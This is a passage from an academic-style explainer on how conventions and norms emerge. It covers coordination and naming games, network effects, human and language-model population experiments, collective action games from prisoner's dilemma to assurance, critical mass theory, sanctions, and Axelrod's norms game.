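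Suppose a match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and a driver who has always kept left remembers one match followed by two mismatches. Left has a total of −1 and right, which the driver has never tried, has 0, so the driver switches to the right. If the driver had remembered two matches and one mismatch, left would total 1 and the driver would stay there. The negative score is essential, because if mismatches scored 0, an action that a driver had never tried could not have the higher total. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in a coordination game of this kind, the probability of reaching a convention approaches 1 as the agents keep playing.

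### The naming game

Both rules assume that the options already exist, but in language somebody has to invent the words. The computer scientist Luc Steels devised the naming game to test whether a shared language could organize itself, and Baronchelli and others published a minimal version in 2006, according to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*.

In the minimal version, each agent keeps an initially empty inventory of words for an object. In every meeting, one agent is the speaker and another is the hearer. The speaker picks a random word from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty. If the hearer already has that word, the meeting is a success and both agents delete all their words except that one. If not, the hearer adds the word to its inventory.

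Here is one way that a game with four agents could go:

| Meeting | Speaker and hearer | Word | Inventories of the two afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Ben | dax (new) | Ana: dax; Ben: dax |
| 2 | Cleo to Dev | wug (new) | Cleo: wug; Dev: wug |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | dax | Ben: dax; Cleo: wug, dax |
| 4 | Cleo to Ana | dax (success) | Cleo: dax; Ana: dax |
| 5 | Ana to Dev | dax | Ana: dax; Dev: wug, dax |
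| 6 | Dev to Ben | dax (success) | Dev: dax; Ben: dax |

After two meetings, each word is in two agents' inventories. In the fourth meeting, Cleo could just as easily have said "wug". Ana would then have added it to her inventory, and "wug" might have won. The outcome did not depend on the words themselves, and no agent was trying to bring the whole group into agreement.

In the naming game, an agent must have heard a word before it can succeed with it, which makes the game different from plain copying. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, explain that when agents only imitate one another, chance can easily reverse a word's lead. The number of rounds to consensus then grows in proportion to the population, with everyone playing about once per round. In the naming game, successes reinforce a lead. If anyone can meet anyone, the number of rounds grows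 only with the square root of the population, so four times as many agents need about twice as many rounds.

### Why populations split into local conventions

Agents seldom meet everyone, so different groups can settle on different conventions. Americans call the same drink "soda", "pop" or "coke" depending on the region. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, attribute this to people's tendency to mimic speakers who live near them. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, cite Young's data on sharecropping in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

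The tipping point explains how such differences can last. An agent responds to the share of its own neighbours who use A, not the share in the whole population. Suppose a thousand agents stand in a ring and each meets only the two nearest on either side. Three agents in a row use A and the other 997 use B, with equal payoffs. Each of the three has two neighbours who use A and two who use B, so none of them would gain by switching. The agents just outside the group have no reason to join it either, so both conventions can survive.

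If A had twice the payoff of B, the same ring would help A spread. An agent just outside the group would switch to A, because half its neighbours use A and only a third are needed, and the group would grow. If every agent met every other, three users of A in a thousand would be too few for A to spread. Local networks can thus protect a small group with a better convention, but they also protect conventions that are no better than the majority's.

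Villatoro worked on these subconventions, giving simulated agents two tools he called social instruments. Observation lets an agent see what others in the network are doing, beyond the partners it meets. Rewiring lets it replace a link that brings no benefit. In his simulations, the two together dissolved subconventions that otherwise persisted. This makes sense in the ring, where the group of three survives only because its members deal mostly with one another. Rewiring alone could instead preserve subconventions if it cut the last links between two groups.

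### How much agreement counts

Researchers usually say that a norm has emerged once a fixed proportion of the population has adopted it. Anagnou and Salge report that this proportion ranges from 35 to 100 per cent in the literature on agent systems. A threshold of 35 per cent is very low for a convention, because two rival conventions could both pass it in the same population.

Other studies count successful meetings. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) requires more than 98 per cent of recent meetings to end in a match. If a share *x* of a well-mixed population uses one word and the rest use another, two random agents match with probability *x*² + (1 − *x*)². A success rate of 98 per cent needs about 99 per cent of the agents to use the same word. If 90 per cent do, the success rate is only 82 per cent. But in a network with local conventions,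 most meetings can succeed without the whole population agreeing on one word, so it is worth measuring both the success rate and agreement across the population.

### An experiment with people

Centola and Baronchelli tested the naming game on volunteers recruited online. Two players at a time saw a picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not, though nobody could go into debt. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. The face stayed the same throughout. The players did not know how many others there were, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group.

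Only the network varied between versions. In one, players stood in a ring like the one above, with four neighbours each. In another, each player had four randomly chosen neighbours. In the last, any two players could meet.

The ring network did better at first, and in some groups of 24, half the meetings were successful as early as round 4. But after 25 rounds the success rate was still no higher than 75 per cent in either the ring or the random networks. In both, no name ever spread to more than 45 per cent of the players, and the leading name averaged about a third or slightly less. By the most lenient threshold in the literature, a few of these divided groups might have counted as having a norm.

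When any player could meet any other, players failed more often at the start because they rarely met the same partner twice. These early failures helped by keeping small groups from settling on their own names. One name passed 60 per cent by round 12, and every player was using it between rounds 20 and 22. A group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24.

Players in each group suggested more names than there were players, and the results were the same when they had to choose from a fixed list of ten. This suggests that they didn't agree simply because everyone typed a popular name. The naming game also described individual players well. About 95 per cent of their choices were ones that an agent following its rules could have made.

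The evidence on networks is thinner than these clear results suggest. Each network had only two main trials with 24 players, and these lasted about 25 rounds. Centola and Baronchelli's own simulations with 48 agents suggest that a random network would reach full agreement after about 180 rounds, and a ring after more than 1,000. The local conventions in the experiment may therefore have been temporary, though on a ring they could last a long time.

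In a survey afterwards, everyone in the groups that had agreed could report the winning name, but nobody knew how many people were using it. These groups probably lacked the common knowledge that Lewis requires, since players who did not know who was in the population could hardly know what all its members knew, so Young's definition fits them better.

People do not always need a convention to coordinate. Drivers rely on one, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that pedestrians walking towards each other often work out how to pass as they go. They describe an experiment in which two players moved towards a larger and a smaller reward, and neither got anything if both went for the same one. Players who could see each other moving mostly adjusted on the spot when the rewards were 1 and 2 cents. They were more likely to develop a stable rule, such as taking turns, when the rewards were 1 and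 4 cents.

Conventions can also form more slowly when agents have more information. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching task that baboons had previously done. The pairs formed arbitrary rankings of the colours to guide their choices, but took longer when they had more information. When an experienced player worked with a newcomer, a ranking emerged faster, but it differed from the one the experienced player had used before.

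### An experiment with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with 24 copies of the same language model. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings and its score, and included an instruction to maximize its own points. The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a population.

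The four models tested were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All have since been superseded. Populations of every model came to share one letter, within 15 rounds for all but Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing among all 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though any letter would do, and the favourites differed between models. The researchers limited the choice to Q and M to test whether the process of reaching agreement could itself cause this. An agent with no history picked each letter about half the time. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 tries, yet all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M. The researchers call this collective bias because it appears in the group but not in an agent's first choice.

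The bias comes from how a model reacts to its history. Llama 3.1 repeated a letter after a match and changed it after a mismatch well over 95 per cent of the time, a pattern that favours neither Q nor M. But after two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third meeting, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time, and that lead grew with further meetings.

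The researchers also tested how firmly a population held its convention. They started with everyone agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention, along with the earlier results:

| Model | Populations settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Population in the committed-agent test |
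|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 | 1 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 | 11 | 24 |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q and drifted to M without any committed agents, so a shared Q was not stable for that model. Claude's results are much closer to what a neutral agent would produce. If each letter were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would still occur about 8 per cent of the time, so this pair of letters is weak evidence of collective bias in Claude.

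Most of the committed groups were well short of half the population, which is the tipping point. Groups this small can still change the norm because committed agents never switch back, while ordinary agents respond to a handful of recent meetings. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If a quarter of the population is committed to a new letter, about 10 per cent of ordinary agents will happen to have met mostly users of that letter, and they switch. This raises the letter's share from 25 to 33 per cent, so more agents meet it often enough to switch. The share then rises to 40, 49 and 61 per cent, and eventually reaches 100 per cent. If only a tenth are committed, fewer than 1 per cent of the others switch at first, and the share stalls at about 11 per cent.

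People behave in a similar way. *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials* (Centola and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which confederates kept entering an alternative name until the game ended. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that such experiments support a critical share of about 25 per cent, and that theoretical models put it between 10 and 40 per cent.

### Does shared training explain the agreement?

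Copies of one model have the same training, which may include the literature on naming games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents could simply be reproducing their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would converge, though less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg add that the experiment's code keeps only the last matched word after a success, which makes further matches on that word more likely whatever the model does.

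In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that keeping the matched word is a standard part of the naming game and does not make agreement across a population trivial. Different pairs can match on different words, and keeping those words would then hinder agreement across the population. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. A model that thinks it has a single partner is not applying what it has read about populations. A model reciting the best strategy would also stick to an established letter, but committed agents got these populations to abandon theirs.

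The reply deals well with the idea that models recall how such experiments end, but it does less to show that training is unimportant. The models presumably learned from human text to repeat what worked and change what failed, and a population needs little else to reach agreement. But Centola and Baronchelli's volunteers also brought habits to their experiment, and we still say that their convention emerged. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

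Training has a stronger influence on which convention wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible memory and used these responses to simulate much larger populations choosing between two words. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of populations settling on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the populations grew. Luck in the first few meetings can decide which word wins in a small population, but it averages out in a large one, so the model's slight bias determines the result.

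For a given model and set of words, every population above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and words. The chosen word was not always the one that single agents preferred. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", for example, but populations of six or more leaned the other way. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings.

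Anagnou and Salge conclude that above this size the shared word is no longer a norm, because their definition requires that similar populations be able to end up with different norms. The word is still a conventional norm under the arbitrariness test in the previous section, because the other word would have served the agents just as well. This is true even though anyone who has studied the model can predict which word the agents will settle on.

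Agents can agree on a convention even when they are not identical copies. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games with mixed populations, covering seven model families, the stronger model's convention took over. Language models tend to repeat the most common word in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently, so the others adapt to them. Someone who adds a few powerful agents to a shared platform could therefore set its conventions without intending to.

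## The collective action problems behind essential norms

A population can settle on a side of the road without any enforcement because each driver wants to match the others. Villatoro and colleagues thought that essential norms, by contrast, needed outside rewards or penalties. But in some of the collective action problems they list under essential norms, a member gains by contributing as long as enough others do.

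### Collective goods

In a collective action problem, the good that a group's members produce together is called a collective good. Villatoro and colleagues take its two features from the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn. First, it is impractical to exclude people who did not contribute. Strikebreakers, for example, receive the higher wages that a strike wins. Second, additional users add little to the cost, though this is a matter of degree. A radio broadcast costs about the same whether a hundred people listen or a million.

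In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who can enjoy a good without contributing to it will not act on a shared interest unless each gets a private reward for helping or a penalty for refusing. *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (Oliver and Marwell, 2001) describes experiments in which Marwell tested this on students. They could pay into a fund that the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the whole group, including those who had paid nothing. The students paid in much more than economic theory predicted, though less than would have been best for the group, and only graduate students in economics behaved as Olson expected.

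### The collective action game

Villatoro and colleagues model the problem as a game between one member and the rest of the group. *V* is the value of the complete good to each member, *c* is the cost of contributing, and *p* is the share of the good that one member produces alone. The table gives the member's payoff, with figures for *V* = 10, *c* = 4 and *p* = 0.2:

| | The others contribute | The others do not |
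|---|---|---|
| The member contributes | *V* − *c* = 6 | *pV* − *c* = −2 |
| The member does not | (1 − *p*)*V* = 8 | 0 |

If everyone but this member contributes, the good is worth 8 instead of 10. The member is still better off not contributing, because contributing would mean giving up 4 to gain 2. The same is true if the others do not contribute. Everyone therefore has a reason to hold back, and each member gets 0 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two neighbours with the rubbish.

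Villatoro and colleagues state two conditions for the game to be a prisoner's dilemma:

*V* − *c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*V* and *pV* − *c* ≤ 0.

Subtracting *V* from both sides of the first condition gives −*c* ≤ −*pV*, so *c* is at least *pV*. The second condition rearranges to the same inequality. Both require that a contribution cost the contributor at least as much as it brings them.

A prisoner's dilemma also requires that everyone do better when all contribute than when no one does, so *c* must be below *V*. If *c* were 12 in the example, both of the published conditions would hold, but universal contribution would leave each member with −2 instead of 0. Leaving aside ties, the full condition is

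*pV* < *c* < *V*.

The two published conditions coincide because *p* is the same in both columns. A contribution changes the contributor's payoff by *pV* − *c* whatever the others do, so contributing either always benefits them or never does. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, similarly conclude that when each contribution adds the same amount to a good, each person should give either everything or nothing, whatever the others choose. They note that such goods are not very common.

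Experimenters often use an equivalent game in which they multiply each contribution by *r* and split the result equally among *n* players. As *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains, the game is a dilemma only if *r* is between 1 and *n*. Below 1, contributions destroy value, and above *n*, a player gets back more than he or she put in even if no one else contributes. This range is the same as the condition above, with *p* = 1/*n* and *r* = *V*/*c*.

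### Heckathorn's production function

For most goods, the effect of a contribution depends on how many people have already contributed. Oliver and colleagues give the example of residents who telephone city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call might raise the chance of a repair to 40 per cent, the second to 70 per cent and the third to 80 per cent, with further calls adding little. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls might raise the chance to only 1 per cent and the next 20 to 10 per cent, but another 20 could worry city hall enough to raise it to 90 per cent.

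A production function describes how the amount of the good depends on the contributions. Villatoro and colleagues use one from Heckathorn:

*L* = 1 − (*D*/*N*)^*F*.

*L* is the level of the good, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). *N* is the number of members, *D* is the number who do not contribute, and the exponent *F* controls the shape of the curve. If 3 of 10 members contribute, *D*/*N* is 0.7, and the group gets 30 per cent of the good if *F* is 1, 51 per cent if *F* is 2, and 16 per cent if *F* is 0.5.

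Suppose a group has ten identical members, and the complete good is worth 8*c* to each of them. The table shows how much each successive contribution adds to the value that every member receives:

| Contribution | *F* = 2 | *F* = 1 | *F* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.52*c* | 0.80*c* | 0.41*c* |
| 4th | 1.04*c* | 0.80*c* | 0.50*c* |
| 5th | 0.88*c* | 0.80*c* | 0.54*c* |
| 8th | 0.40*c* | 0.80*c* | 0.80*c* |
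| 9th | 0.24*c* | 0.80*c* | 1.05*c* |
| 10th | 0.08*c* | 0.80*c* | 2.53*c* |

A contribution costs *c*, so a player gains by contributing only where the entry is above *c*. With *F* = 1, no entry is above *c*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody contributes although everyone would get 7*c* if all did.

With *F* = 2, each of the first four contributions returns at least *c* to the member who makes it, but the fifth returns less. If exactly four members contribute, no one gains by switching. The four get 4.12*c* each and the other six get 5.12*c* each, so everyone would rather be one of the six, which makes this a chicken game. All ten would be better off if everyone contributed, but that would not last, because a member who stopped would save *c* and lose only 0.08*c*.

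With *F* = 0.5, a member gains by contributing only if they expect at least eight of the other nine to contribute. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one in which no one contributes and one in which everyone does. If all ten contribute, each gets 7*c*, and a member who stopped would get only 5.47*c*.

The game depends on the value of the good, *V*, as well as the shape of the curve. If *V* were only 3*c*, a contribution would return less than *c* to the contributor under any of the three curves, so all three would give a prisoner's dilemma. With ten members, *F* = 2 gives a chicken game when *V* is between about 5.3*c* and 100*c*, and *F* = 0.5 gives an assurance game when *V* is between about 3.2*c* and 19.5*c*. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, derive the same pattern for groups of any size. When the cost is neither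 too high nor too low, diminishing returns give the incentives of chicken and increasing returns give those of assurance.

Many goods have an S-shaped curve, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. No single value of *F* produces this shape, so Villatoro and colleagues let *F* change as more people join in their example of a demonstration against a dictatorship. The first protesters achieve little, later ones achieve more, and the last ones make little difference.

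Peña and Nöldeke describe an extreme case in which the good appears only when at least a fixed number of people contribute. Suppose six of ten people must help to lift a boat. Helping is worthwhile only if exactly five others help, because with fewer the boat stays put and with more it rises anyway. In a stable outcome, either exactly six people lift or no one does. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which tests groups of language models, also treats goods with a threshold as a separate problem from linear ones.

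### Five games

With two players, the possibilities reduce to five games. The payoffs below are those of Villatoro and colleagues, seen from one player's side:

| Game | Both contribute | Only the other contributes | Only this player contributes | Neither contributes | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Neither contributes |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | One contributes |
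| Assurance | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Both or neither |
| Privileged | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both contribute |
| Altruist's dilemma | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Neither contributes |

Chicken is named after a scenario in which two drivers approach each other on a street and one has to give way. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) explains. In the driving game of the first section, by contrast, neither driver minded which side they settled on.

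Peña and Nöldeke distinguish two motives for not contributing, greed and fear. Greed is the gain from not contributing when the other player contributes, and fear is the loss from contributing when the other player does not. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, chicken involves only greed, and assurance involves only fear. The temptation test detects greed but not fear, because it assumes that others keep the rule.

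In the privileged game, members have neither motive. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn 1996) explains that if the good is valuable enough relative to the burden of contributing, a member who holds back loses more than he or she saves. In the linear example, this happens once *V* exceeds 10*c*. A designer then has no need to add penalties for not contributing, because the agents would contribute anyway.

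In the altruist's dilemma, the good is worth less to each member than a contribution costs. Suppose *V* is half of *c* in the linear example. Each contribution then costs *c* but brings every member only 0.05*c*, or 0.5*c* in total. If a norm made everyone contribute, each member would end up 0.5*c* worse off than if no one did.

People might still demand such a norm, because each member gains a little from every contribution someone else makes. Heckathorn's example is the holiday gift exchange in his extended family. Senior relatives decided that the adults were spending too much on one another, so each adult drew one name from a hat and bought a gift only for that person. Considerate people can easily get into this position, because each does what the others would like.

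The altruist's dilemma also exposes a weakness in dividing norms into two classes. "Everyone must contribute" passes both tests for an essential norm in the second section, since a different rule would not have served equally well and members are tempted to break it. But members would have been better off under the rule "No one contributes". It therefore makes sense to check that *c* is below *V* before asking how to enforce a norm.

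### Essential norms that need no sanctions

Villatoro and colleagues place all these games under essential norms, though they call the privileged game and the altruist's dilemma trivial. They write that a society will accept essential norms only if there are external rewards. This is plausible for the prisoner's dilemma. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a public goods game in which a language model's average contribution fell from 81 to 31 per cent of its funds between two stages of training, but stayed near the maximum when players could punish one another. The claim is too broad when applied to the other games.

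In the assurance game, "Everyone contributes" is self-enforcing. In the ten-member example, a member who broke the rule while the others kept it would lose 1.53*c*, so the group needs no penalty to maintain the norm. The rule is not arbitrary, unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on, because players benefit from others' contributions whether or not they contribute themselves. In the two-player game, the other player's contribution raises a player's payoff from 0 to 5 if the player also contributes and from 1 to 3 if not.

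We could defend Villatoro and colleagues by reading "accept" as "start to follow", because a group in which no one contributes will not change by itself. The first contributor would lose 0.59*c. But starting a norm can require much less than maintaining one. Suppose a trusted sponsor promises to repay every contributor's cost if fewer than nine people contribute. Contributing is then better whatever the others do, so all ten contribute and the sponsor pays nothing.

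The same promise would fail in the prisoner's dilemma with *F* = 1. If the other nine contributed, the tenth member would have no claim to a refund and would still save 0.2*c* by not contributing. Assurance about what others will do is enough when fear is the only obstacle, but it does not remove greed.

In the chicken game, the self-enforcing norm is a division of roles. Villatoro and colleagues describe the problem as deciding which subgroup should contribute. In the example with *F* = 2, a rule that named four contributors would hold without sanctions, because any of the four would lose 0.04*c* by stopping and any of the other six would lose 0.12*c* by starting.

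Without a way to tell who should contribute, the best pattern the ten members could settle into would be for each to contribute about 36 per cent of the time. Sometimes too many would contribute and sometimes too few, and they would average 4.19*c* each. If they took turns, with four contributing at a time, they would average 4.72*c*. A rule that only sets whose turn it is can therefore be valuable.

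Such a rule leaves each member well short of the 7*c* they would get if everyone contributed. Peña and Nöldeke prove that for a large class of chicken games, the stable level of cooperation is always below the best level. Sanctions could make up much of this shortfall, but they need not extend to everyone, because the tenth contribution costs *c* and is worth only 0.8*c* to the whole group. A designer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost of enforcement, which is a different question from whether any norm can survive without enforcement.

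Even in the prisoner's dilemma, agents can make contributing worthwhile without an outside reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that artificial agents agree in advance to give one another a fixed proportion of their future rewards. In the linear example, a contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.2*c* and raises the payoff of each of the other nine members by 0.8*c*. If every member gave a fifth of their payoff to the others in equal parts, a contributor would break even, and with any larger share a contributor would gain. The agents do not have to punish anyone for failing to contribute, but something has to make them carry out the transfers.

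A norm that provides a collective good therefore does not necessarily need sanctions. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, had already argued that many problems of providing such goods are not prisoner's dilemmas. According to Oliver and Marwell, Heckathorn later showed that the prisoner's dilemma occupies a fairly small part of the range of possible games. That is weak evidence of how often people face one, since real problems may cluster in that part of the range.

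### Critical mass

In the assurance game, the main difficulty is getting started, because no one wants to be among the first to contribute. Oliver (2004) wrote in course notes that goods with increasing returns have no free-rider problem, which is right once nearly everyone contributes.

Oliver and colleagues looked for a solution in a critical mass, a small part of a group that makes large contributions while most members do little or nothing. When each contribution adds less than the one before, the critical mass provides some of the good and everyone else free rides. When each adds more, the critical mass makes the early contributions, which add the least, and others join in once contributing becomes worthwhile for them. The committed agents that overturned conventions in the previous section did something similar.

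A group of identical members cannot contain a critical mass. In the example with *F* = 0.5, contributing first is worthwhile only for someone who values the good at 19.5*c* or more, but all ten members value it at 8*c*. If eight of them valued it at 20*c*, those eight would contribute in turn, and it would then be worthwhile for the other two to join. This could be a problem for a society of copies of one program, because no copy has more reason than another to go first. Its designer could give some agents a larger interest in the good, or program a few to contribute regardless.

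One person can be enough to solve a collective action problem if that person has a large interest in the outcome and the means to act on it. Oliver and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close, which would cost each homeowner $20,000. A $100,000 court case would save the school. No ordinary homeowner would pay for the case alone, but a developer with 50 of the homes to sell would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so would pay for the whole case.

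They also consider a homeowner called Jones, who would lose $30,000 if the school closed and has $10,000 to give. If $10,000 alone raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, the gift is worth $468 to Jones, who loses $9,532 by making it. But if it prompts others to give the remaining $90,000, Jones comes out $20,000 ahead. People who expect others to follow their example therefore have a reason to go first. This reasoning fails when returns diminish, because an early contribution then gives others less reason to contribute.

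Under an "all or none" contract, the homeowners agree to dissolve the fund and return everyone's money if anyone fails to pay by a deadline, so no one has to guess whether the others will pay. Without the contract, Jones would have to value the school at $641,026 to justify giving $10,000. With a contract that raises the full $100,000, any value above $10,000 is enough. A wildcat strike can work similarly, since workers who see too few others walking out can go back to work.

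The theory also challenges Olson's view that larger groups have more trouble acting together. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Oliver and Marwell argue that this holds when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly changes, larger groups should act more often because they are more likely to include a few people with enough interest and resources to begin.

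The evidence for critical mass is mixed. In 2001, Oliver and Marwell still held that small groups are often at the core of collective action, but they conceded that there was little empirical support for contracts as an explanation. People seemed more often to signal their intentions or to count on influencing others. Oliver and Marwell also discuss Susanne Lohmann's study of the Leipzig protests between 1989 and 1991, in which she argued that protest grew faster when moderates joined early. Her argument fits poorly with a theory that gives the main role to the people with the strongest interest.

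It can also be hard to tell which game a group is playing. Protest is a standard example of increasing returns, but *Mapping the Production and Mobilization Functions of Collective Action* asked 880 students about a hypothetical student protest and found that, on average, they expected each additional protester to make less difference than the last, though individuals varied. If the students were right, the organizers of such a protest should worry less about finding people to go first than about people staying home because enough others are already going.

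## How sanctions hold an essential norm in place

In an assurance game, people contribute once they know that others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, this knowledge isn't enough, because each person gains by not contributing, whatever the others do. A sanction can remove this gain if it is heavy enough and rule-breakers face it often enough.

### The sanction condition

Suppose a target gains *g* by breaking a rule while everyone else keeps it. With probability *q*, someone catches the target and imposes a penalty that costs the target *f*. Breaking the rule is then worth *g* − *qf* more than keeping it, on average. A target who cares only about average payoffs will keep the rule if

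*qf* > *g*.

In the shared yard, a neighbour whose partner carries rubbish to the bin gets 5 by dropping rubbish and 3 by carrying it, so *g* is 2. If someone notices every offence, any penalty above 2 is enough. The penalty must be above 4 if someone notices half of the offences, and above 20 if someone notices one in ten.

A weaker sanction can still change the game. Carrying rubbish pays 3 if the other neighbour does the same and 0 otherwise. The table shows what dropping it pays after we subtract the expected penalty *qf*:

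| Expected penalty | Dropping, if the other carries | Dropping, if the other drops | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Privileged |

If the expected penalty for dropping rubbish is 1.5, each neighbour would carry it if the other dropped it, but would drop it if the other carried it, so one of them ends up keeping the yard clean for both. If the expected penalty is 2.5, each neighbour does better by carrying rubbish, whatever the other does.

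The condition assumes that only offenders are punished. If someone who keeps the rule still has a probability *e* of being punished by mistake, the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*f* > *g*, because a penalty deters only to the extent that breaking the rule makes the penalty more likely. With *q* at ½ and *e* at 1/10, the penalty must exceed 5 instead of 4.

A reward for keeping the rule also works if it is larger than *g*, but it has to go to everyone who complies, whereas a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, Oliver accordingly found that rewards suit cases where a few contributors are enough and punishments suit cases where everyone has to contribute. She adds that groups often use punishment unevenly and that it can cause hostility that disrupts the cooperation it enforces.

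The penalty can also be the loss of future cooperation. *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs, in which each meeting leads to another with probability *δ*. Suppose each neighbour carries rubbish until the other drops some, then never carries it again. A neighbour who drops rubbish gains 2 today but gets 1 instead of 3 at every later meeting. The expected number of later meetings is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the sanction condition is 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 2, which holds when *δ* is above ½.

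Withdrawing cooperation works less well as a punishment in a large group. A resident who responds to litter by littering harms the whole street, and anyone who missed the first offence sees only the retaliation. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) note in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* that withdrawing cooperation can be misunderstood in this way, and that a norm gives people a way to punish only the offender.

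### Second-order free riding

Punishing an offender takes time and may start an argument, and the punisher bears these burdens alone. Suppose 20 people share a street, each piece of litter harms everyone except the litterer by 1 unit, and scolding a litterer harms the scolder by 2. A scolding that prevents one more piece of litter spares the other residents 19 units of harm in total, but only 1 of those units would have fallen on the scolder, so everyone would rather somebody else did the scolding.

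This is second-order free riding, or leaving others to punish rule-breakers. It repeats the original problem with punishment, since the group needs punishment to get contributions and punishing is itself a contribution. The problem is less severe when a single scolding has a lasting effect. If it prevented three pieces of litter, the scolder would gain more than they lost by scolding.

People punish even offences that did not affect them, which is especially puzzling. Bendor and Swistak ask why A should "punish B for what B did to C". They prove that in any non-trivial repeated game between pairs, a pattern of behaviour can resist newcomers who act differently only if it includes punishment by third parties. They also prove that some norms that survive this way are inefficient, so punishment can sustain useless rules as well as useful ones.

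Their theorems concern which patterns last once they are common, so a group still needs people willing to punish. Horne (2007) argues in *Explaining Norm Enforcement* that people enforce norms partly for the benefits of enforcement and partly because they depend on one another. A resident who often needs favours from the neighbours, for example, has more reason to want their approval.

### Axelrod's norms game

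In 1986 Axelrod used a simulation to see whether agents that could punish one another would come to cooperate. Each of his 20 agents has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which can take any of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The program starts with random values and then, as Galan and Izquierdo set it out, repeats these steps:

1. An agent gets a chance to defect. The program draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent will see the defection, and the agent knows this number.
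2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. It then gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. If it cooperates, nobody's payoff changes.
3. An agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This costs the punisher 2 and the defector 9.
4. After every agent has had four chances to defect, the program creates a new generation. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program then adjusts the total back to 20.
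5. Mutation makes small random changes. Three binary digits encode each trait, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when the program copies it.

A norm of cooperation exists when boldness is low and vengefulness is high. It has collapsed when boldness is high and vengefulness is low.

The sanction condition explains how a run begins. If the other agents have an average vengefulness of *V*, a defector gains 3 but can expect 19*SV* punishments, which together lower its payoff by 171*SV*. When *V* is ½, defecting raises an agent's expected payoff only if *S* is below about 3.5 per cent, so bold agents do badly and boldness falls.

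Vengefulness then falls too, because an agent that leaves punishment to others avoids a loss of 2 each time. At first this makes little difference, since hardly anyone defects. But once average vengefulness is below about 3.5 per cent, an agent that defects at every opportunity gains on average. Eventually a mutation produces such an agent, and its descendants take over the population.

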